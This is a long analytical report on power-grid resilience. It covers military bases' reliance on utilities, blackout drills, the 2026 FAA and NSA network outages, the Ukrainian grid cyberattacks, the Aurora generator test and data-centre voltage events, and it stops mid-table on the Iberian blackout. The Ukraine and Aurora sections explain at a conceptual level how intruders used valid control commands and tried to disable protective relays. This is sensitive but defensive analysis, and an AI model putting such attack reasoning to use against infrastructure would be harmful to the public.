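A base on land is vulnerable in a way the Yorktown was not, because it gets nearly all its electricity from a network that the armed forces don't run. *Powering the Fight* (Emanuel, Rogers and Rickerson, 2026) traces how this dependence developed. In the two world wars, the US grid mattered to the military mainly because it supplied weapons factories. Bases used it for searchlights and, later, code work. Cold War radars and command computers needed far more power, and the military began to install backup generators. Today, staff at US bases carry out cyber operations, support drone missions and analyse intelligence for troops abroad, so a local outage can interrupt a battle on another continent.

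The arrangement was reasonable as long as outages were rare and short, which the Pentagon traditionally assumed. *Defense Critical Infrastructure* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 34 assets that the Pentagon considered most critical. All 34 needed electricity continuously, and 31 got it mainly from commercial grids. GAO called them "assets", though later writers often call them installations. Some were abroad, and the Pentagon did not own five of them.

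Other figures in the audit show how little the military knew about its exposure. Its installations got about 99% of their electricity from outside their boundaries, yet the Pentagon had coordinated with the local electricity provider for only seven of the 34 assets. It had assessed the vulnerability of 14 of the 34 under its main programme. GAO reviewed ten of those assessments, and none explicitly considered how an outage of several weeks would affect particular missions.

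Congress and the Pentagon have since changed the rules more than they have reduced bases' dependence on utilities. In 2015 Congress created a legal category for the power lines and substations that serve critical defence sites. The law keeps information about them secret but doesn't require utilities to restore them first. No federal or state rule requires a utility to reconnect a base before an ordinary household, according to *Electricity demand is rising* (Dockery, Rickerson and Bazilian, 2026). California has exempted agencies essential to national defence from rotating outages since 1980, but the exemption doesn't cover repairs after a storm.

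Section 2920 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* sets a stricter requirement. By the end of fiscal year 2030, the energy each base needs for its critical missions must be available at least 99.9% of the time, which allows 8.8 hours without power a year. For the most critical missions, the Pentagon can demand up to 99.9999%, which allows about half a minute without power a year. Backup power counts towards these targets, although the law directs the military to favour permanent sources on the base over emergency generators.

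The Army and Navy want up to 14 days of backup power for critical missions, and the Air Force up to seven. Emanuel and colleagues say most bases have not reached these goals, and they doubt that diesel generators could run for two weeks without mechanical trouble or missed fuel deliveries. In *The Hidden Security Challenge*, Santos (2026) drew on 26 interviews with defence, energy and government specialists and found that people tend to assume a base has enough backup power without checking whether it works. An executive order requires the Army to have a small nuclear reactor running on a US base by 30 September 2028.

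It is hard to say how much safer the bases have become. Dockery and colleagues still cited the 2009 count in August 2026 and argued that the dependence had deepened because newer equipment uses more power. Hangars for the F-35 fighter, for example, need 150% more electricity than those for the aircraft it replaces. But GAO counted assets by their normal source of power and did not measure how long they could run without it, so a base could add two weeks of reliable backup and its assets would still be counted among the 31.

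During a winter storm in February 2021, Texas grid operators cut off customers in rotation, and 12 of the state's 15 military installations lost power for several days, according to Dockery and colleagues. Jonathon Monken of the consultancy Converge Strategies gave the same count in KSL's *Are your lights on and are they on for the military?*, but said only that the bases lost power "for some amount of time". One of Dockery's co-authors, Wilson Rickerson, is a founder of Converge Strategies, so both counts probably come from the same source. The count may well be right, but the length of the outages is uncertain.

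Monken added that backup power on the base solves only part of the problem. By his figures, 98% of installations depend on private communications networks and 86% on private water and sewage services, and 60% of their staff live off base. A base with backup power may therefore still lack telephone service, water or staff.

Military bases can also help the civilian grid. During a heatwave in August 2020, a utility in San Diego asked the Marine Corps air station at Miramar to use its microgrid, a small local grid that can run by itself. The station then drew less power from the utility, which left enough for about 2,000 homes.

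### Drills that cut the power

Disconnecting a base from the grid is the most direct way to test whether it can manage on its own. The military calls this a black start exercise or an energy resilience readiness exercise. The U.S. Code requires the outside supply to stop before the backup generators start, so the exercise includes the initial loss of power. The base must then show that its backup systems can start by themselves, take over the load and carry it until grid power returns.

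MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, has run blackout drills on military bases since 2018. The MIT News article *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases* describes the method.

1. The laboratory's team visits the base several times, studies each building and its mission, and plans how to disconnect the power safely. People who depend on one another but have never met often do so at this stage, and they fix some problems before the drill.
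2. The base loses its outside supply with little warning to most people there, for up to 15 hours. Its own staff have to deal with whatever happens. Some drills add a scripted emergency, such as a cyberattack on control systems.
3. The team writes a report that lists the main events in each building by time, links related failures and recommends repairs.

Gest (2025) reports in *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness* that engineers watch the backup systems during blackout drills on Army bases, and that the base then sends a plan of corrections to its superiors. Utilities have often volunteered to switch the power off and back on in the middle of the night.

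Lincoln Laboratory counts blackout drills at 33 installations, affecting more than 800,000 people. The true number of drills is probably higher, since the Army, the Air Force and two companies now run their own. The drills have also become more frequent. The Pentagon had held four by the time officials described the first results to Congress in 2019, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *DoD's new climate drill* (Cusick, 2022) counted drills at five Army and ten Air Force bases. The Air Force aimed to hold ten in fiscal 2025 alone, according to Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson in Alaska.

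The law requires each of the three military departments to hold blackout drills on at least five installations a year, or at least 15 in total. In December 2024, Congress extended the requirement from 2027 to fiscal 2032. At the 2019 cost of $250,000 to $500,000 each, 15 drills would cost $3.75 million to $7.5 million a year, a small fraction of the roughly $5 billion the Pentagon spends on power for its domestic bases.

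When Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey cut its power on 19 November 2020, generators started at some buildings but not at others (Stapleton, 2020, *JB McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst Pulls the Plug*). Many bases had been testing their generators every month, but some of those tests ran the engine for a few minutes without disconnecting the building from the utility. Such a test shows that the engine starts, but not whether the generator takes over when the supply fails or which rooms it feeds. Staff sometimes believed that a generator supplied their whole building when it supplied only part of it.

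Other failures came from parts that nobody had thought of as backup equipment. Computers need battery power for the seconds before a generator takes over, and some batteries were too old to provide it. In one case, a large communications room shut down, leaving people without phones and computers. Air conditioning is often not on the emergency circuit, so computers that still had power overheated and shut down. At one base, the water pressure dropped just as a switch reset, and the fire-suppression system filled a hangar with foam. Checking the pump and the switch separately would probably not have revealed the problem.

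Some of the hidden dependencies were not technical. Childcare centres without backup power had to close, so soldiers and airmen left their posts to collect their children. On some bases drinking water soon ran out or sewage began to overflow. Part of a city near one base in Georgia relied on the base's power plant, so the planners had to include the city in the exercise.

The manager of the Army's programme told Gest that most of the faults were easy to correct once they were found. Fort Hood in Texas won funding for several projects because of its drill. Units also practise working without computers. The 48th Fighter Wing's *Amped up and ready* describes a drill at Lakenheath in England in which a munitions controller kept the log by hand.

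A drill still tests much less than a real emergency would. Fifteen hours is less than 5% of the 14 days that the Army and Navy aim for, so a drill of that length may not reveal a generator that wears out in the second week or a fuel contractor who can't get through. The law limits the drills it requires to five days. The surrounding region also normally keeps its power during a drill, so the water company and the telephone network keep working. A 2022 exercise across three bases in Colorado partly addressed this problem by simulating a wider outage.

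According to the Department of Defense's *Black Start Exercises and Energy Resilience Tabletop Exercises*, the Pentagon also allows a tabletop discussion of scenarios when a real disconnection is not feasible. The bases that would suffer most from losing power may therefore never have tested a real disconnection. A tabletop discussion is unlikely to show how far events would differ from what senior leaders expect, which Robert McMahon, a former assistant secretary of defense, told Congress was the most important lesson of the early drills.

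### The air traffic network on 13 November 2026

Two government networks failed in the same week of November 2026, and neither failure involved the electricity supply. On Friday 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted takeoffs nationwide. The stop lasted about five hours, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026); other reports put it at more than four. Konkel's *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (2026) reported that it delayed more than 10,000 flights. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day but did not attribute all of them to the stop, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

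The failure began at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was replacing old telecommunications equipment. A new device set off a flood of messages that overwhelmed the FAA's network and disrupted communications at 17 centres. L3Harris took several hours to find the source, according to CBS News' *During nationwide ground stop, L3Harris struggled to find location of system outage* (2026).

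Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy described the flood as "a loop of data". He did not explain the mechanism in detail, but loops are a well-known danger in networks. Suppose each device passes every message it receives to two others, and the connections form a loop, so the copies keep coming back. One message becomes two, then four, and after 20 rounds there are more than a million. The copies soon use up the network's capacity, and ordinary messages can't get through. A fault at one small site can therefore stop traffic between sites that are working properly, including the messages engineers need to find the fault.

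The companies and officials involved agree that the flood happened but disagree about who was to blame. The first official account, on 14 November, described an "equipment issue" during an upgrade (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*). On 30 November, L3Harris (2026) said that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper to fibre-optic cable had made the problem worse. The company asked the manufacturer to modify the software.

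Antonio Neri, chief executive of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the manufacturer Juniper, had already denied that the equipment was at fault. According to *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* (Ryan, 2026), he said the device was not a router and had worked as L3Harris had configured it, with an unnecessary feature switched on for sending one message to many recipients.

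The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the preliminary cause was a "bad installation". A fault in the main fibre-optic line had kept the new router from configuring itself properly, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). Duffy told senators the next day that L3Harris had configured the router wrongly and had not monitored the network adequately. He also admitted that the FAA had not supervised the company closely enough, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

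These explanations are partly compatible. A wrong setting could have started the copying, a faulty line could have triggered it, and an incompatibility between devices could have let it spread. But each party stressed the part that was mainly someone else's responsibility. Responsibility is still unsettled, and Duffy's department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring. L3Harris welcomed the inquiry but disputed Duffy's claim that it had withheld test logs.

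Whoever was to blame, one installation could disable a national network because nothing between El Dorado and the rest of the system stopped the flood. L3Harris said that it had tested the network's hardware and software for years and had moved thousands of sites from copper to fibre largely without interruption. That record shows that most installations succeed, but it gives little information about how far the damage spreads when one fails. The Yorktown's good assessments likewise gave no information about how the ship's software would handle a zero.

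### The NSA outage and the suspicion of an attack

On Tuesday 17 November, NSANet, an internal network that National Security Agency (NSA) employees use for classified information, went offline. The agency said its systems had suffered "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and that its most critical capabilities kept working. It did not give a cause or say how much of the network was affected, according to Tucker and Toropin (2026), in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*.

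JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and Apple also had outages within a few days, which led people to ask whether the failures were connected. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said they were neither a cyberattack nor coordinated by a foreign state. He explained that many organisations were patching and upgrading old systems at the same time, and that such work sometimes goes wrong.

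The evidence against a cyberattack is stronger for the FAA outage than for the NSA outage. On the day of the ground stop, officials could say only that they saw no indication of an attack, which is weak evidence when engineers have had only hours to look for the fault. By early December, L3Harris, its suppliers and the FAA had traced the failure to the work in Arkansas. They disagreed about the details, but none of them blamed an intruder. For the NSA, the public has only the agency's short statement and Clayton's assurance. Both point to maintenance, but neither identifies what failed.

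Clayton's wider explanation is plausible but unproven. The FAA, the NSA and Apple all had trouble during upgrades, updates or maintenance, which fits his account. But he did not show that more organisations than usual were changing their systems that week, or that any two outages had a common cause. With so many large networks, several can fail in the same week by chance.

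## The attacks on Ukraine's grid and what a false command can do

On 23 December 2015, intruders remotely opened breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies, leaving about 225,000 customers without power. It was the first publicly acknowledged blackout caused by a cyberattack. Almost a year later, a program opened the breakers of a substation near Kyiv, and part of the capital lost power for about an hour.

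| | 23 December 2015 | 17 December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Three regional distribution companies | One substation of the national transmission grid |
| Power lost | About 225,000 customers | About 203 MW, a fifth of Kyiv's night-time demand |
| Duration | Up to six hours | About 1 hour 15 minutes |
| What opened the breakers | People using the companies' control systems remotely | Malware that sent the commands itself |
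| How supply returned | Crews operated the substations by hand | Staff switched the equipment to manual operation |

It is hard to tell which blackout was larger, because investigators counted customers in the first and Ukraine's grid company counted megawatts in the second.

### Intruders at the operators' controls

At about 15:30 on the day of the first attack, operators at one company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open breakers. At about the same time, intruders sent commands to the control system of a second company, Kyivoblenergo. Half an hour later, cursors began to move at a third company. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) compiles this sequence from published accounts.

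A US government team went to Ukraine and interviewed staff at six organisations. According to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, several people outside the companies had operated the breakers remotely. The companies believed the intruders had obtained valid logins beforehand. The team could not examine the technical evidence, but many separate accounts agreed with one another and with the documents the team found. In July 2021 the US government attributed the attack to the Russian state.

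To prepare, the intruders got into the companies' office networks through emails with infected attachments, stole passwords and went on to the control networks. SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's centre for sharing threat information, concluded in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) that the intruders had been inside the networks for more than six months. Idaho National Laboratory thinks the first infected emails may date from May 2014.

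The intruders caused the blackout by opening the breakers themselves, with the same controls the operators used every day. Idaho National Laboratory called this the "engineered functionality" of the control systems. The intruders also used two pieces of malware, BlackEnergy to get in and KillDisk to slow the repairs. Early reports blamed the malware for the blackout, but SANS and E-ISAC found that neither piece could have caused it.

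Each command was therefore valid in form. It came from an accepted account and was for opening a real breaker, which operators do routinely, for example before maintenance. Software that checked only those points would have let every command through. Whether opening a breaker does harm depends on which other lines are in service. A utility also has no routine reason to open breakers at dozens of substations in half an hour, but a program that checks commands one at a time can't detect that pattern.

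Allowing only approved programs to run, a common defence against malware, would not have stopped the breaker commands because the intruders used approved tools. SANS and E-ISAC suggested that control software require the operator to confirm such commands, and that each workstation control only its own part of the territory. Confirmation would have done little to stop an intruder who already controlled the operator's mouse, unless it had to come from another person or device. Limiting each workstation's territory would have reduced the damage from each hijacked workstation but not prevented it. Neither measure involves predicting what a command would do to the grid, a kind of check that researchers have since tried on AI agents.

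CISA advised utilities to plan for a control system that is working against safe operation. Most emergency plans cover only a control system that is working properly or one that is broken. In Ukraine, the control system was working, but attackers were operating it.

### Closing the breakers by hand

The intruders also tried to keep the power off. They disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, erased data on the companies' computers and scheduled some backup power supplies to shut down. They flooded Kyivoblenergo's call centre with thousands of calls, which SANS and E-ISAC think was meant more to frustrate customers than to hide the extent of the outage.

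These measures disrupted the remote controls but left the lines, transformers and breakers essentially intact. The companies took their SCADA systems offline and sent engineers to the substations to close the breakers by hand. Kyivoblenergo's outage lasted three hours, and power was back everywhere within six hours.

Remote control took much longer to recover. More than two months after the attack, the companies were still running the substations manually, so any new fault would have required another trip by a crew. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and reached only a small share of the country's customers. But they thought the companies themselves would probably rate the effect as high or critical.

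The number of substations affected is less certain than the number of customers. SANS and E-ISAC counted at least 27 and suspected the true figure was higher. Their report also lists 30 at Kyivoblenergo alone. Idaho National Laboratory later put the total at more than 50.

### A program that sent the commands

The 2016 attack hit Ukrenergo, the company that runs Ukraine's national transmission grid. At 23:53 on 17 December, one of its substations just outside Kyiv lost power. Ukrenergo reported that two distribution companies lost 144.9 MW and 58 MW (UNIAN, *Serious power failure reported in Kyiv region over weekend, reasons named*). Its acting head, Vsevolod Kovalchuk, said the loss was about a fifth of what Kyiv consumes at night (IBTimes UK, *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*).

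The security company ESET named the malware Industroyer, and another, Dragos, named it CrashOverride. Idaho National Laboratory's second *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), on the 2016 attack, describes it as the first known malware designed specifically to attack a power grid. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) calls its action semi-autonomous. People had probably entered Ukrenergo's office network early in 2016. In December they collected passwords, found a computer connected to both the office and control networks, and installed the program there. The program then sent the breaker commands without a person entering them.

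As in 2015, the attack used legitimate functions of the control system. The malware could send commands in four standard formats that power equipment accepts, and the equipment carried them out. Automation mainly made the attack easier to repeat. Opening breakers by hand at 100 substations takes many people or a lot of time, but a program prepared for each site can send commands to all of them at once. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* warned in 2017 that the malware's makers had built it as a framework for attacking grids in other countries too.

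Ukrenergo's staff switched the equipment to manual operation and began to restore supply after 30 minutes. They finished in an hour and 15 minutes, according to a post by Kovalchuk quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016). The company put all its automatically controlled sites under local control until the investigation ended.

In both years, power returned within hours because the breakers still worked and the companies had staff who could operate them without the control system. A utility that had removed its manual controls, or had too few crews to reach its substations, would probably take longer to recover from the same attack.

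### The attempt to disable the relays

Another component of the malware could make a certain type of protective relay unresponsive until somebody restarted the relay. The manufacturer had published a fix for the flaw in 2015, but many utilities had not installed it. When ESET described the component in 2017, investigators did not yet understand what the attackers could gain from disabling relays at a substation they had already switched off.

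Dragos later proposed an answer, which Greenberg (2019) explained in *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*. Dragos worked out from Ukrenergo's network logs that the attackers first opened every breaker at the substation. About an hour later they disabled the substation's computers, which left the staff unable to see what was happening, and then they tried to disable four relays. Dragos inferred that the attackers expected engineers to hurry to switch the power back on by hand, without knowing that the relays no longer protected the equipment. In its own summary, Dragos describes the blackout as only the first step towards possible physical destruction.

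A missing relay is dangerous because of the way current heats equipment. The heat produced each second is proportional to the square of the current:

heat per second = I² × R

Here I is the current and R is the resistance. A short circuit that raises the current to ten times its normal value produces heat 100 times as fast. If a relay cuts the current after a tenth of a second, the equipment receives as much heat as in ten seconds of normal operation. If the current flows for ten seconds, the equipment receives almost 17 minutes' worth of heat, with hardly any time to cool.

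The attempt failed because the attackers sent the commands for the relays to the wrong network addresses. Idaho National Laboratory attributes this to a programming error. Dragos thought the cause was probably a configuration mistake but could not fully explain what happened. A person at a console might have noticed that the relays were not responding.

It is unclear whether the commands would have caused damage if they had reached the relays. Disabling a relay does not itself overload anything, so damage would have required a later short circuit or overload. The substation may also have had backup relays. Timing is another problem for the theory. If the attackers disabled the computers an hour after the blackout began, they did so at about 00:53, half an hour after Ukrenergo started restoring power and 15 minutes before it finished. In one passage, however, Idaho National Laboratory dates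 the loss of the computers to just before midnight, which would have left the attackers enough time. Disabling the relays late would still have been dangerous, because the substation would have run without them until someone noticed.

The evidence that the attackers intended to cause damage is therefore better than the evidence for how much they could have caused. Disabling relays does not prolong a blackout when the breakers are already open, so it is hard to think of a purpose other than damage. In 2017 Dragos expected attacks with this malware to cause outages of hours or a few days. It later estimated that power could have been out for weeks or months, but that estimate depends on the assumption that the damage would have occurred, because a burnt-out transformer may take months to replace, while an open breaker takes minutes to close.

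### The Aurora test

The US government had already shown in 2007 that commands alone can damage a large machine. In a test called Aurora, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory repeatedly disconnected a 27-ton diesel generator from a power grid and reconnected it while the two were out of step. The mechanical stress eventually damaged the generator, according to *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (Electric Power Research Institute, 2011).

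The voltages of a generator and a grid both rise and fall many times a second. They are in step when they peak at the same moment. A generator that loses its connection speeds up, because its engine is still driving it but the grid no longer takes its power, so its peaks drift away from those of the grid. If both have the same voltage V and the angle between them is δ, the voltage across the open breaker is:

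ΔV = 2 × V × sin(δ/2)

It is safe to close the breaker when the generator and the grid are in step, because δ and the voltage difference are then both zero. If they are half a cycle apart, δ is 180 degrees and the difference is twice the normal voltage, so closing the breaker drives a very large current through the generator. As the grid pulls the heavy rotor back into step, this current produces a sudden torque, or twisting force, that the shaft and windings have to withstand.

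The command to close the breaker is the same whether or not the generator is in step with the grid, so a program that checked only who sent it and whether the breaker existed and was open could not tell a routine reconnection from a destructive one. Telling them apart requires measuring the voltages on both sides of the breaker. Grid engineers have long had devices for this, called synchronism checks, which compare the size, frequency and phase of the two voltages and allow the breaker to close only if they nearly match. A synchronism check protects the generator from a mistaken operator as well as from an attacker, provided that whoever sends the command cannot also switch off the check.

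EPRI nevertheless saw a possible gap in the usual protection of generators and motors, and wrote that four years after the test, most utility staff who worked on protection knew little about the threat. NERC first notified utilities in 2007. In October 2010, it required them to report on their countermeasures by 13 December and then every six months until they had finished (NERC, 2010). According to EPRI, the order applied to almost 1,900 utilities and owners of generating equipment.

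The test proved that the damage is physically possible, but not that an outsider could easily cause it. The engineers had direct access to one generator and could repeat the reconnection at will. An attacker would first have to reach the controls of a suitable machine and get past its protection. Neither of the Ukrainian blackouts involved this kind of damage. A switching error could produce the same stress, so protection against it is worthwhile even for utilities that don't expect an attack.

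### Attacks since 2022 and the effect of missiles

More attempts followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That April, ESET and Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported that they had stopped an attack that used a new version of Industroyer against high-voltage substations. Another attack succeeded in October 2022. The security company Mandiant reported a year later that Russian intruders had used a utility's own control software to open breakers at a substation, causing an outage on a day of mass missile strikes. Mandiant did not disclose the location or the number of customers affected.

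Missiles and drones have caused far more outages in Ukraine since 2022 than cyberattacks have. On 13 November 2026, parts of the country had blackouts all day after strikes on the grid (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's grid operator kept all-day blackouts in parts of the country*). On 2 December, some Kyiv residents had electricity for only two or three hours (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*).

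If all 225,000 customers in the 2015 attack had been without power for the full six hours, they would have lost 1.35 million customer-hours of supply. A customer who has power for only three hours a day loses 21 hours, so about 64,000 such customers lose as much in one day. Destroyed transformers also keep the power off for longer than opened breakers, which a crew can close by hand.

On the same day in December 2026, hackers took down the website of Kyiv's electricity distributor, where residents look up when their power will be on. The attack made the blackouts harder to live with, but Antoniuk found no indication that it affected the power supply itself.

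### Confirmed and unconfirmed cases

The Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016 are the best-established cases of a cyberattack cutting off electricity. Several investigators examined each one, and their accounts agree on the main points. The public account of a cyberattack causing an outage in October 2022 is also credible, but it depends mainly on Mandiant, and missile strikes the same day make it hard to separate the cyberattack's effect from theirs.

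Other attacks have disrupted power plants without causing a blackout. *Iran-linked hackers knock UK power plant offline in cyber attack* (Nirman, 2026) reported that a small generator in Britain was offline for four days after an attack in July 2026. British officials said the wider grid was never at risk, which is plausible because grids keep reserves for the loss of much larger units. The attack on Polish wind, solar and heat plants in December 2025 did not cut off customers either.

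Parts of Caracas lost power on 3 January 2026, during the US operation to capture Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro, and the cause is unconfirmed. President Donald Trump attributed the outage to "a certain expertise" of the United States, which many people took to mean a cyberattack. That is possible, but his remark is much weaker evidence than the logs and recovered malware from Ukraine. US forces also bombed targets in and around Caracas that night, so physical damage could explain some or all of the outage.

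There is less reason to suspect an attack in Israel. IsraelInfo's *Блэкаут в Израиле* reports that at about 8 p.m. on 26 November 2026, the power failed almost simultaneously in places as far apart as Bnei Brak, near Tel Aviv, and Beersheba in the south. The next day, Industrial Cyber Brief's *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026) relayed a Times of India report that described a cyberattack and raised the question of whether Iran was responsible, but noted that nobody had confirmed the cause.

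Cedar News' *Power Restored in Israel After Short Circuit Triggers 20-Minute Outages* (2026) reported that the Israel Electric Corporation blamed a short circuit and said the outages had lasted about 20 minutes. According to mako's *הפסקת חשמל הורגשה הערב ביישובים רבים בארץ* (2026), a short circuit in the feed to a generating unit led to load shedding, and other units then started up to replace the lost power. This explanation comes from the company, which might prefer not to admit an attack, but it fits what people saw, because load shedding can cut off distant cities at the same moment without an attack.

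The first reports after an outage are seldom enough to establish its cause. In the days after the 2016 blackout, Ukrenergo still considered equipment failure a possible cause, and ESET did not publish its analysis of the malware until June 2017. Hackers may also claim outages they did not cause. JNS's *Problem at Haifa station generates electric outages across Israel* reported that a fault at a Haifa power station led to cuts across the country, and that the electricity company denied a hacker group's claim of responsibility.

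## Automatic equipment that spread a disturbance: Virginia in 2024 and Iberia in 2025

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a short circuit on a power line in Virginia led data centres to take about 1,500 MW of demand off the grid. On 28 April 2025, solar and wind plants in Spain disconnected one after another as the voltage rose, and within 90 seconds mainland Spain and Portugal had no power. Neither event was a cyberattack. Investigators traced the first to a failed part on the line. After the second, the chair of Europe's association of grid operators said nothing in the findings indicated an attack, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage*. In both cases, automatic devices disconnected equipment to protect it, and so many did this together that they spread the disturbance.

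### Three voltage dips in a minute

The Virginia event began when a lightning arrester, a device that diverts surges into the ground, failed and left a permanent short circuit on a 230-kilovolt line. Relays disconnected the line, and automatic equipment then tried three times from each end to reconnect it, which caused more short circuits because the fault was still there. The first attempts from the two ends coincided, so there were six short circuits in 82 seconds, including the original, according to NERC's review of the incident, *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and the voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. The line's protection worked correctly every time.

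Data centres get through such dips with uninterruptible power supplies, which switch the computers to batteries almost instantly. Battery systems typically switch back to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers, so the grid loses the demand only briefly. Some sites use a flywheel and a diesel engine instead, and staff usually have to reconnect these sites by hand.

Some data centres also had logic that counted the dips. After three within a minute, it typically moved the site to backup power and kept it there until someone reconnected it to the grid. Bauer (2025) called this "3 strikes you're out" in a presentation on the incident.

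When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The sites left together because they all experienced the same dips and typically had the same limit. The logic is sensible for a single building, since repeated dips may mean more trouble is coming. NERC's timings show no 60-second period with more than four dips, so a limit of five would not have triggered the logic. Longer pauses between attempts to reconnect the line could also have prevented the loss. NERC now advises utilities to consider data centres when they set up automatic reconnection.

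### Why losing demand endangers a grid

Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the loss of this much demand. Losing demand leaves a surplus of generation, which raises the frequency. In July 2024 the frequency reached 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to return to normal. The rise was small because all the generators in the eastern interconnection shared the surplus.

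Distant generators help much less with voltage. A power line both produces and absorbs reactive power:

surplus = B × V² − X × I²

Here V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are fixed properties of the line. Suppose a line produces 60 units of reactive power and absorbs 60. If the current halves, the line still produces 60 units but absorbs only 15, and the extra 45 units raise the voltage. In 2024 the voltage rose to 107% of normal, and operators had to switch off capacitor banks to bring it down.

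On 22 July 2026, a similar rise in voltage made more data centres disconnect. PJM, the regional grid coordinator, and the utility Dominion reported that a mechanical failure had put another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service. Data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, and data centres using another 1,099 MW then disconnected.

Total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, the largest drop of this kind in PJM's history. The two waves add up to slightly more than that, perhaps because some of the demand had already returned. PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes (the standard allows 30), with no significant harm to the grid. Demand that returns all at once can also cause problems, so NERC wants utilities to agree with large customers on how fast they reconnect.

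### Alerts first and binding rules later

NERC has so far required utilities to answer questions about data centres, but not to fix the problem. In September 2025 it sent them an alert with recommended practices. Their replies showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for such customers. NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted the losses of demand.

NERC issued its strongest type of alert on 4 May 2026. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that demand was dropping or oscillating within seconds, which left operators little or no time to respond. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven "Essential Actions". Utilities should, for example, collect the protection settings of data centres, calculate how much demand could disappear at once,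 and install devices that record what each site does during a fault. They should also test new sites, where possible, at 10% above and below normal voltage with the computers installed and running.

Utilities had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress by 3 August, but under its terms they did not have to take the actions it listed. NERC sent the alert to utilities rather than data centre owners, who were not subject to its standards. The central problem was the behaviour of equipment inside the data centres, and NERC could only ask utilities to coordinate improvements with their customers "where possible".

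On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding rules by the end of the year. The proposed standards passed their final industry ballot in October and would cover computing sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

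The first set will not specify how deep or long a voltage dip a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting, an ability called ride-through. PJM expects NERC to add this requirement in 2027. Texas's utility commission approved its own ride-through rules earlier, in July 2026, according to *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026).

The 50 MW threshold may also leave a gap. Thirty separate sites of 49 MW would each fall below it, but if they had the same settings, they could together take 1,470 MW off the grid, about as much as in 2024.

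### The half hour before the Iberian blackout

The Iberian blackout was the most severe in Europe in more than 20 years, and the first there caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. Its two leaders came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026. The account below draws mainly on ENTSO-E's briefing, *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), and on POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the 472-page report.

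On a sunny spring day, Spain was exporting about 5 GW, and solar and wind output were normal for the season. But the voltage had been fluctuating noticeably since 10:30.

From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage on the peninsula rose and fell about every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced this oscillation to converters in one area of southern Spain. Converters are the electronics that connect solar plants and similar sources to the grid. A slower oscillation, repeating about every five seconds, followed from 12:19 to 12:22. It was a familiar type, in which distant parts of the European grid swing against each other.

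Spanish and French operators responded under an agreed procedure. They reduced Spain's exports to France, switched more lines into service and set the direct-current link between the countries to carry constant power. The oscillations died down, but the voltage rose. Lower exports reduced the current on the lines, and the added lines spread it more thinly, so the lines absorbed less reactive power.

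The operators also had fewer shunt reactors connected to hold the voltage down. These are large coils that absorb reactive power, and Spain's operators connect and disconnect them by hand. The voltage had dipped during the oscillations, so the operators had disconnected some of the reactors. At 12:32 only about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was connected. The oscillations had stopped by then, and the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts on a network designed for 400.

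### From a rise in voltage to a total blackout

The voltage began to rise again at 12:32:00. Large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, partly because power markets work in fixed blocks of time and plants can change their output sharply from one block to the next. The table shows what followed.

| Time | Event | Power lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Small wind and solar units disconnect or cut output, and net demand on local grids rises | About 525 MW |
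| 12:32:57 | A transformer serving solar and wind plants near Granada disconnects | 355 MW |
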